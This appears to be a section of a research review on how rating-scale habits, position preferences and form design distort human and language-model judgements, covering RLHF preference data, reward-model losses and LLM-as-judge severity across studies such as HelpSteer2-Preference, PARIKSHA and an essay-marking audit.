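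The bonus had no meaningful effect on any of the measures. This is weak evidence against paying for accuracy in general, because an average participant had a one-in-ten chance of £0.75, worth 7.5 pence. Many errors were also hard to spot however motivated people were. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the labelling rules.

### Accepting a suggestion and trusting its source

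A judge may accept a suggestion because "correct" is the easier answer or because the AI system seems reliable. The first reason is a category preference and should depend on the rating form, whereas the second is trust and should depend on where the suggestion came from.

Requiring a value changed the form but not the AI, so any extra acceptance it caused is hard to attribute to trust. Beck and colleagues also found signs of trust. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The quality of the first three suggestions had no effect on how people judged the rest, so any trust they had did not change after a short run of good or bad performance.

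The link with attitudes is only a correlation, and acquiescence could contribute to it if most of the survey's statements favoured AI. Researchers could separate trust in AI from a preference for answering "correct" by attributing the same suggestions to a person, or by asking "Is this wrong?" instead of "Is this correct?". The experiment included neither variation, and it had no group that worked without suggestions.

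Sceptics are not necessarily better checkers either. More than half of the suggestions were wrong, which favoured people who leaned towards "incorrect". Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 35% of correct suggestions, while a more trusting person catches 65% and wrongly rejects 25%. On the seven tables, the sceptic would be slightly more accurate, at 71% to 69%. If the system were wrong only 5% of the time, the trusting person would be more accurate, at 74% to 66%.

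High agreement between judges is also weak evidence that the labels are correct. Beck's dissertation notes that studies reporting good results from suggested labels often rely on this agreement, which can be high simply because all the judges saw the same suggestion.

### Letting judges say "unsure"

A judge who can't decide between labels still has to pick one unless the form offers an option such as "don't know". In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 30 people had to say whether short phrases came from a description of a laptop or of a jacket. For "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", 63% chose "don't know / unsure". Without that option, these 19 people would have had to guess. If they had all guessed "laptop", it would have won the majority vote however the other 11 voted.

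Researchers disagree about whether the "unsure" option is worth having. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), in which people labelled images of digits, maintains that the option does not encourage satisficing and helps to identify ambiguous items. Beck's dissertation, however, warns that judges may choose "unsure" at the slightest doubt, and concludes from the 2022 experiment that the option's value remains unclear. Surveys also give some reason for caution, since many people who said "don't know" about nuclear power turned out to have opinions. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that judges need to be paid for honest "unsure" answers, so the same budget buys fewer labels.

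How researchers handle "unsure" items also affects the dataset. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are harmful, and judges are unsure about 60 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones but label all the others correctly. If the researcher drops the 100 unsure comments, 140 of the remaining 900 are harmful, or 15.6% instead of 20%, even though every remaining label is correct. These 900 comments also include none of the hard cases. If a classifier is trained and tested on them, its test score would overstate how well it works on a website where hard cases make up a tenth of the comments.

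## How much does it distort the preference ratings used to train language models?

Developers of language models also rely on a simpler kind of label, in which a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. They use these preference ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how good people will find an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

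### From choices to rewards

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a reward, r, and converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(first answer wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. If the first answer's reward is 0.5 higher, it wins 62.2% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, it wins 88.1% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make this loss as small as possible:

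loss = −ln σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)

Suppose judges compare a detailed answer with a concise one 100 times and prefer the detailed answer 60 times. The total loss is smallest when the detailed answer's reward exceeds the concise answer's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Comparing two answers removes the effect of severity, because a strict judge marks both down equally. But judges can still favour an answer because of its position on the screen, and they can differ in how readily they call a pair a tie or describe one answer as "much better".

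### When "slightly better" becomes a number

Many rating forms ask how much better the preferred answer is. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to discard this information and keep only the direction of the preference. A judge's fondness for strong words then has no effect on training. Developers who do use the strength give each category a number, m, such as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and put it into the loss in one of two ways:

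margin loss = −ln σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer − m)

scaled loss = −m × ln σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)

*Llama 2* (2023), a report on Meta's language models, uses the margin loss, which pushes the rewards for the two responses further apart when the judge expressed a stronger preference. The scaled loss, from Nvidia's dataset paper *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), has the same effect as repeating a comparison m times in the training data, where m is the strength of the preference.

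The table shows the reward gap that each loss would produce from the 100 comparisons above. A positive gap favours the detailed answer, which always wins 60 to 40.

| How judges describe their preferences | Direction only | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say "slightly better" | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| All say "better" | 0.41 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| All say "much better" | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.41 |
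| The 60 say "slightly better", the 40 say "much better" | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

With the margin loss, the reward gap grows when raters all use stronger labels, even if the vote is the same. A gap of 2.32 corresponds to a 91% chance of winning, far above the actual 60%. This fits Meta's finding that the margin made its reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference but also pushed the rewards towards two extremes. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefits were diminishing, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

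The scaled loss is unaffected if all judges use the same strength, but otherwise it gives more weight to judges who choose strong categories. In the last row, the 40 votes for the concise answer count as 120, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher even though it got fewer votes. This may be reasonable if those 40 judges cared more, but if they just say "much better" more readily, their response style has reversed the result.

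The strength categories seem to contain some useful information. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same data with all three losses and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. The scaled loss scored 92.7, while the margin loss and the direction-only loss both scored 91.5. When training started from a model that could already predict helpfulness scores, the scaled loss scored 93.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the direction-only loss 92.7. These gains are small, but they would be unlikely if judges chose between "slightly better" and "much better" purely out of habit.

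Groups of judges can differ greatly in how strong a preference they report. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 40,476 pairs of answers from more than 6,400 people for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. In the general, science and coding parts of the dataset, most ratings clustered around "better" for one answer or the other. In the multilingual part, they clustered around the middle of the scale. One company, Scale AI, recruited the judges for the first three parts, and another, Translated, recruited those for the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its judges, deliberately or not, to give stronger ratings. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers, because they came from an older collection called ShareGPT.

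Neither explanation alone is enough. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their ratings were strong. Scale AI also supplied the judges for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose ratings clustered in the middle. The pattern could come from a combination of the two, or from changes in the instructions or the models. If the difference partly reflects the judges' habits, the parts of the dataset with stronger ratings had too much influence on training, because Wang and colleagues trained their reward models with the scaled loss.

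### A favoured place

Position preference adds a term, b, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first answer wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + b)

A positive b favours the first answer and a negative b favours the second. Suppose a system's answers have a true advantage of 0.5, so that it should win 62.2% of comparisons. Its observed win rate depends on the size of b and on where its answers appear:

| Size of b | Always in the favoured place | Always in the other place | Random order |
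|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 0.13 | 65.2% | 59.1% | 62.2% |
| 0.31 | 69.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 59.8% |

If b is 1, a fixed order can make the stronger system look far better than it is or make it lose to the weaker one. Random order prevents both errors. It still understates the stronger system's advantage, since a win rate of 59.8% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.40 instead of 0.5, but it can't make the weaker system win on average.

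A reward model of this type also scores each answer separately, without information about its position on the screen, so it can't learn to favour a position. The judges' bias towards one position can distort what the model learns only if one kind of answer appears there more often than another, for example because a developer always shows the new model's answers second.

The best-documented position bias in human preference data is small. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%, while the rest averaged out to no preference. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large in about 9,000 pairs. If the answers were evenly matched, the gap would imply a b of about ln(41.6/36.5), or 0.13, towards the second position. The true value could be higher, because position bias changes few results when one answer is clearly better. If the two rewards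 typically differed by 2, b would have to be about 0.31 to produce the same gap. Even a bias of that size is nearly harmless when the answers are shown in random order, as the table shows.

The lean towards the second answer may not be a bias. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Before comparing the answers, judges had also scored each one from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The second answer scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, which is almost the same lean as in the comparisons. A preference for the option "Response 2" can't explain these scores, because the judges were scoring the answers one by one. Better second answers would explain them, but so would judges being more impressed by what they had read last.

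The strength of the preferences is some evidence of a bias toward the second answer. Ratings of "slightly better" favoured the second answer by 18.5% to 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of its 5.1-point lead. Stronger preferences favoured it by only 23.1% to 21.7%. If the second answer led because it came from stronger models, those models would normally win some comparisons clearly, so the lead should also appear among stronger preferences. A habit that judges fall back on when they can't decide would mainly affect slight preferences. But models that were usually only a little better could produce the same pattern. Showing the same pairs to other judges in reverse order would help settle the question.

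Raters in the newer dataset show no consistent preference for the second answer. On a scale from −3 to 3, with positive numbers favouring the second answer, the average was +0.030 for general prompts, +0.023 for science, +0.042 for the multilingual part and −0.128 for coding. With 8,857 coding pairs, chance would rarely produce an average beyond ±0.04, so the lean towards the first answer in coding is unlikely to be chance. Because the lean changes direction between parts of the dataset, the simpler explanation seems to be that the 17 models that wrote the answers were placed unevenly in the two positions, though programmers may also have habits of their own.

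*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of 30 language models in ten Indian languages, directly tested whether the order of answers affects people's choices. Workers compared two answers on a smartphone and could choose either one or a tie. Each model appeared equally often as A and B. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. People also showed no particular preference for A or B overall. Position can therefore have changed at most about a tenth of the verdicts, and ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for some of those changes.

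However, each verdict was the majority vote of three people, which is more consistent than a single person's verdict. Suppose there are two options and each judge gives the usual verdict 85% of the time. Two single-judge verdicts would match about 75% of the time, but two majority verdicts would match about 89% of the time. The swap test is therefore good evidence about panels of three, but an individual judge could be considerably less consistent. Automated judges can also be less consistent. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they gave the same verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons.

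People can favour one position even when their recorded preferences split evenly between the two. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that humans preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time across 27,734 comparisons. But the researchers took these comparisons from existing datasets and randomly chose which answer to call A and which to call B. The result would therefore have been close to 50% even if every judge had picked whichever answer appeared on the left when they rated the pair.

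Position can matter more when one choice takes less effort. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other. They press Tab to accept the top one and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. The tool randomises the order, but a busy programmer may accept the top suggestion without reading the other.

For this reason, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) used only the records in which the programmer had accepted the second suggestion. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't show how common careless acceptance was. It also leaves a dataset in which the human choice is always "second". Anyone testing an automated judge on such data has to shuffle the order again, because otherwise a judge that always answered "second" would agree with people perfectly.

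### Doing without ties

The HelpSteer2-Preference rating form had no option for equally good answers. Judges had to prefer one answer and choose one of three strengths for that preference, or say that neither answer was valid. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage judges from staying neutral and to make them look harder for small differences.

This partly worked. Judges consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score. Two answers can both deserve a 3 out of 5 without being equally good, and a forced choice can reveal the difference. Converting separate scores into preferences would have lost this information, and Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that reward models trained on such converted data were worse.

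Without a tie option, judges who can't tell the answers apart may pick one at random, as survey respondents did when a scale had no middle category. Random choices do little harm if the developer uses only which answer was chosen, since an even split trains the reward model to score the two answers equally. A more serious problem is that "slightly better" then covers both small preferences and guesses. The form for Llama 2 added a fourth level of preference strength, "negligibly better / unsure", which still made judges pick a side but separated most guesses from slight preferences.

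Judges who are offered a tie may not use it when they should. The workers in *PARIKSHA* chose ties more often than GPT-4 did, but when both answers contained invented information, the workers still picked a winner in 53% of cases and GPT-4 in 87%. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because one answer can be less wrong or better written than the other.

Developers can also remove close pairs after collecting the ratings. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people rated most pairs on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no 0. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings for each pair. They discarded the pair if those ratings were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest whole number. They left the pairs that rounded to 0 (22% of the remainder) out of the training data.

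Under these rules, a pair enters training only if all three ratings favour the same answer. Two opposing ratings can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. A mix of three such ratings averages −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair is excluded. Discarding disagreements is bound to raise agreement between judges. This explains why weighted kappa rose from 0.49 for the raw ratings to 0.88 for the final data, so the second figure measures the consistency of the remaining labels and not the reliability of the judges.

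Requiring all three ratings to agree can also magnify a small position preference. Suppose three judges can't tell two answers apart and each has a 52% chance of choosing the second. All three will choose the second 14.1% of the time and the first 11.1% of the time, a ratio of 1.27. Slight preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second answer by a similar ratio, 18.5 to 14.8, or 1.25. Many of those pairs probably did differ in quality, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a preference too weak to notice in one judge could account for most of the imbalance in the dataset.

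### Scores out of 100

Some researchers ask people to score each answer instead of choosing between two. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, people scored answers on a scale up to 100. Separate scores bring back the response styles that comparisons partly remove. One judge might give two answers 90 and 80, while another gives them 60 and 20. Both prefer the first answer, so the judges count equally if the developer uses only which answer scored higher. If the developer uses the difference in scores as the strength of the preference, the second judge's preference counts four times as much.

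Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference at all, although RLHF assumes that people have a preference about each answer and that the rating task measures it. Political scientists call such responses "non-attitudes", after Philip Converse's finding in 1964 that the same people gave nearly unrelated answers when he repeated certain survey questions. People may also make up a preference on the spot from whatever they notice, or misunderstand the task. In any of these cases, a favourite category could influence the rating more than the answer being rated does.

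To look for such ratings in PRISM, they searched for pairs of nearly identical prompts and answers that the same person had scored. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same both times. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 by the kind of content:

| Classification | Cases | Share | Average difference in score |
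|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 57% | 36.5 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | 32% | 33.1 |
| Problem with the task, such as careless reading | 4 | 9% | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | 22.0 |

One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

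The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores were far apart, so it does not mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The 25 cases make up less than 4% of the 683 pairs. The overall figures are also hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues give the average difference across all 683 pairs as 23.7 points. Since 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 points or more on average, but the 44 exact repeats differed by only 35. Some ratings are clearly very inconsistent, but it's uncertain how many.

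The classification is also open to question. Ghafouri and colleagues treated a greeting as giving people no basis for a preference. But a person who scores the same greeting differently may have seen it next to better or worse answers, and listening tests show how much such context can move a score. A consistency test can also miss the clearest category preferences, since a judge who gives every answer 50 without reading it would be perfectly consistent.

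Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. They compared 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning, and for these, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request sounds more like an engineering question, so the person may have misunderstood it. With only three pairs, unusual wording in one could greatly affect the result.

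The more consistent half of the judges rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the least consistent judges changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise, because less consistent judges tend to take a more permissive view of harm.

The scale could explain part of this link. A judge who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 can't give two ratings that are 15 points apart, so judges with a very low threshold for harm will automatically look consistent. Removing inconsistent judges would then favour strict ones, whether or not their preferences were more genuine. The 18.6% shows that the choice of judges affects the labels, but not that the discarded ratings were meaningless.

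Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable in many tasks where one answer is clearly better, and that an unstable preference can still be useful. If someone chooses answer A on 75% of occasions, a reward model can learn this weak preference. Even guesses do limited damage when they are evenly split. If 20% of choices are such guesses and the better answer wins 80% of the others, it wins 74% overall, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 without changing sign. They say it is still an open question whether removing unstable ratings would produce better reward models.

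### Tired or distressed judges

Another recent proposal concerns judges whose preferences change while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. This would be a preference for a kind of content, not for a category, but their calculation applies to any lean that consistently favours one kind of answer. If a fraction f of the ratings come from affected judges, and these judges are more likely to choose such an answer by an amount δ, then:

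overall chance of choosing it = usual chance + f × δ

With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an answer that would normally win 50% of comparisons wins 53%. This raises its reward relative to the other answer by ln(53/47), or about 0.12. Adding judges who work under the same conditions would not reduce the shift, because they would share the bias.

Training the language model can enlarge the effect. Developers usually include a penalty, with weight λ, to keep the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, a change of Δr in the reward gap multiplies the odds of producing one answer instead of the other by e^(Δr/λ). If Δr is 0.12, the odds rise by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1. The lean towards the second answer in HelpSteer2-Preference was about as large, but training would not enlarge it in the same way if each kind of answer appeared first and second equally often.

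Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from judges. They chose the values of f and δ for illustration, and most of the evidence they cite about stress comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. They plan a pilot study to measure emotional language in three versions of the same openly available language model. The pilot would check whether their measures work, but testing whether the judges' state is the cause would require records of individual judges over time or a controlled experiment.

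## Do language models used as judges have category preferences too?

Language models used as judges also have category preferences, which differ between models, between versions of the same model, and often from people's. Replacing human judges with a model therefore replaces human biases with the model's. The model's biases are cheap to measure, though, because it can rate every item several times. Sunkavalli spent about $460 on more than 110,000 ratings and test calls from twelve models.

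### Nine models on the hate speech questions

Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine models the ten questions that human workers had answered for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. To compare the models with people, the researchers fixed the hatefulness of 70 reference comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from human ratings, then used the Rasch formula to estimate each model's severity.

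All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human judge, which counts as lower severity on this scale. Severity was −0.18 for GPT-5.4, −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B and below −1 for Llama 3.3 70B. A judge with a severity of −0.76 has about 2.1 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers as a judge at 0. In a larger group of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be more severe (r = 0.52), and so closer to people. This could reflect better judgement or changes over time in how developers train models.

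A single severity figure hides large differences between questions. All nine models said "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity would predict, but they were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 88% of both people and models said one comment about disabled people called for violence, but 75% of the people said it called for genocide, compared with one of the nine models (11%). Sachdeva and Boudol think models read the most serious questions literally, yet apply the "hate speech" label to almost any negative language near a mention of a group. They suspect safety training is responsible.

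The models' thresholds also depended on whom a comment was about. Compared with the human scale, all nine had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. Most models also became more severe, meaning less likely to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, when the genocide question came first instead of near the end. The change was significant for Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half.

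### High agreement on a faulty scale

Sachdeva and Boudol also estimated thresholds from the models' own five-point answers to 5,990 comments. The thresholds were in the right order for questions such as sentiment and respect. Insult and status each had one step out of order. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds followed no consistent order, although the models agreed fairly well on two of these three questions:

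| Question | Agreement among models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | 0.723 | 0.553 |
| Violence | 0.758 | 0.697 |
| Genocide | 0.547 | 0.640 |

These figures are Krippendorff's alpha on the 70 reference comments. The models would seem to have used the violence scale better than people did if agreement were the only measure.

Agreement did not reveal the fault because it measures how similarly different judges rate the same comment, whereas the order of the thresholds depends on how ratings change as comments become more hateful. Suppose 48% of moderately hateful comments plainly call for violence, 48% plainly do not, and 4% are unclear. If all nine models answer "agree", "disagree" and "neither" accordingly, their agreement is perfect. But "neither" is a twelfth as common as "disagree", which puts the first threshold ln 12, or about 2.5 units, above these comments.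 "Agree" is twelve times as common as "neither", which puts the second threshold 2.5 units below them. The thresholds are therefore in the wrong order, and adding more models that give the same answers would not correct this.

If the models all tended to skip the middle categories, the thresholds would therefore be disordered while agreement stayed high. Sachdeva and Boudol do not report how often the models used each category, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The models are probably not the only cause. Kennedy and colleagues had to merge the human workers' answers on the same three questions, which suggests that the questions are poorly suited to a five-point scale.

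The models still put the comments in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. This doesn't show that the five-point scales worked, because Sachdeva and Boudol first merged the models' answers in the same way as the human ones, leaving only two categories for each of the three faulty questions. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the models were more or less severe than people overall.

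### Essay marks that change with the model

Sunkavalli's audit, a single-author preprint from August 2026, measured similar effects in essay marking. Sunkavalli preregistered it, fixing his predictions and methods before collecting the main data, although the only evidence of when he did so is his own records. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5; Amazon's Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro; Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick; and Qwen3 32B. They marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. All except Sonnet 4, which became unavailable during the study, also marked 1,400 English essays.

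On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a range of 219 points. Yet every model's scores correlated with the human ones between .47 and .56, so someone choosing a judge by its correlation could hardly have told these two apart. The human scores came from practice websites that do not identify their markers, so they may be too high or too low, but the gaps between models don't depend on them.

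Trained people differed much less than the models. On the English essays, two trained markers' average scores were at most 1% of the scale apart, while the eleven models' averages covered 15–33% of it. This is partly because the averages of eleven judges normally cover a wider range than those of two. The models' averages still varied 8 to 15 times as much by standard deviation, which allows for the number of judges.

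Differences of this size matter when a decision depends on the score. Of all the Portuguese essays, 56% would have passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's if the pass mark had been 600.

Some models also seemed to avoid the ends of the scale. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Grouping essays by the human score produces some of this gap, because an essay can be in the top fifth partly through a generous marker, and a second human marker would tend to score it lower too. Sunkavalli checked this on the English essays by grouping them by one marker's scores and comparing the models with the other marker. The models compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays, did not compress it on the third, and stretched it on the fourth, so their central tendency depends on the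 task.

A model's severity on one task is also a poor guide to its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge of the Portuguese essays, but its scores for the English ones were lower than the trained markers' by 19% of the scale. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some models' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores.

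Changing the version of a model also shifted its scores, by more than chance could explain in all five comparisons:

| Change of model | Average shift in score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | no clear change |

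Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms would lower a school's marks by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well. Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change severity without changing agreement, but agreement changed in four of the five cases. He also found no good evidence for his prediction that correcting for severity would reorder a ranking of the models by agreement, though his test could detect only large reversals.

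These figures may not hold for models released since the two studies, because scores changed a lot between versions, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

### Different hard cases

An automated judge could match people's scores fairly well and still struggle with different items than people do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small, openly available models (up to 14 billion parameters) rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

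The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group to predict every rating from the summary's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion. They called a case hard if the group's ratings were far from these predictions. The two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.371, but their difficulty figures correlated at only 0.089. When the researchers compared the three human experts with the seven largest models, the correlation rose to 0.688 for quality but was still only 0.092 for difficulty.

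Noise could account for some of this gap. With only eight human ratings per case, or three in the expert comparison, a difficulty figure is much less reliable than an estimate of quality. If both groups' difficulty figures had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as 0.09. The differences between criteria are more convincing. For consistency, 75% of ratings were hard for the models and 51% for people, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. These models seem to have particular trouble checking claims against an article.

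Cong and colleagues' study can't show whether the models' scale points worked as intended, because its method forces the thresholds into the right order. Both groups used all five categories, though not equally often.

### Position preference in recent models

Wedgwood and colleagues had three recent models choose between two answers in 27,734 comparisons, with the order randomised:

| Judge | Chose the second answer |
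|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 52.1% |
| People, same comparisons | about 50% |
| People, HelpSteer2-Preference | 53% of the comparisons with a winner |

Neither human figure is a reliable measure of position preference. The 50% comes from answers that the researchers shuffled after people had chosen, and the 53% may partly reflect better models having been shown second.

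A swap test provides a better comparison. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gives the same verdict to the same pair in the same order, a 61.2% share for the second answer means that it would pick whichever answer came second in at least 22% of pairs. The corresponding minimum is 6% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In *PARIKSHA*, swapping the answers changed fewer than 10% of the verdicts from panels of three people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore more sensitive to order than those panels, while the other two models may or may not have been.

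Position preference appears in models from several developers. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 automated judges, showing each pair in both orders. They single out five as sensitive to order: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GLM4-9B, Mistral-Small 3.2 and a version of Qwen3-30B that answers without reasoning first.

### Do models copy people's survey habits?

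In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues found that models' biases on multiple-choice survey questions were generally not like people's, even though models learn from text that people wrote.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, after putting 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to 43 models, the newest of which were GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models tended to choose the option labelled "A", even when it was not first in the list, whereas people who favour early options respond to the position, not the letter. When they averaged the answers over different orders of the options, most models came close to choosing every option equally often, so the content of the questions had little effect on those models'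 answers.

These results are now historical, since all the models are old. The newer models in Wedgwood and colleagues' comparisons leaned towards the second answer, which was also labelled "B". Their task was different, so this doesn't show that the preference for "A" has disappeared. Later models still don't reliably respond as people do. When Reiter and colleagues asked for both hate speech labels together, people used the offensive language label less often and the models used it more often.

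### What does matching human ratings prove?

Researchers usually check automated judges by comparing their ratings with people's, which treats the human ratings as correct. The panel in the earlier example labels 500 of 1,000 comments harmful, although only 300 meet the task's definition. An automated judge that copied the panel would score 100% against its labels while being wrong about 200 comments. A developer would probably reject a judge that followed the definition perfectly, because it would score only 80%.

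Adjusting a judge to match human scores has the same limitation. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each model's average error, then subtracted it. Before the correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's, and 1% did the reverse. Afterwards, the figures were 10% and 16%. The correction makes the model about as severe on average as the human markers, so if they were too generous, the corrected model would be too.

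Automated judges trained on human ratings may also learn the raters' thresholds. None of these studies tested this directly, for example by training one judge on a strict panel's ratings and another on a lenient panel's. The closest evidence is that Kern and colleagues' classifiers seemed to learn some of the differences that the labelling form had caused in how people used the offensive language label.

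Agreement among several models is not independent confirmation either. Wedgwood and colleagues' three models agreed with one another about 82% of the time but with people only about 70% of the time. The models may all interpret the answers better than people do, or they may share a bias. Disagreement with people is just as hard to interpret. The eight models that found no call for genocide in the comment about disabled people may have missed something that most people saw, or they may have applied the question's wording, "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", more strictly than people did.

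## Can design or statistics remove the bias?

Researchers can redesign the rating task or correct the ratings afterwards. Most remedies reduce one kind of preference without changing the others, and a few introduce new errors. Replacing people with automated judges doesn't solve the problem, because automated judges have category preferences too.

### Order and wording

The easiest remedy is to randomise the order of the options. Each option then comes first equally often, so the advantage of being first cancels out in the totals, even though judges may still favour the first option they see. Shuffling the points of a rating scale would make it nonsensical, so Krosnick and Presser recommend using only two versions, one the reverse of the other.

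Showing people different orders adds unwanted variation between their ratings. If the order moves a rating up or down by 0.2 points, two people with the same opinion can end up 0.4 points apart because they saw different forms. Krosnick and Presser doubt that this variation is random, since order affects people with weaker cognitive skills more. The variation could therefore weaken correlations more in one group than in another. A researcher who records which order each person saw can estimate the effect of order and subtract it.

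Reversing half of the questions counteracts acquiescence in a similar way, but it corrects the average better than it corrects individual scores. Suppose a judge answers 4 out of 5 both to "this answer is helpful" and to "this answer is unhelpful". After reversal the second 4 counts as a 2, so the judge's score is 3, which seems neutral. With more thought, the judge might have called the answer very helpful. Krosnick and Presser add that reversed statements must be as extreme as the originals, and words such as "not" make statements harder to answer accurately.

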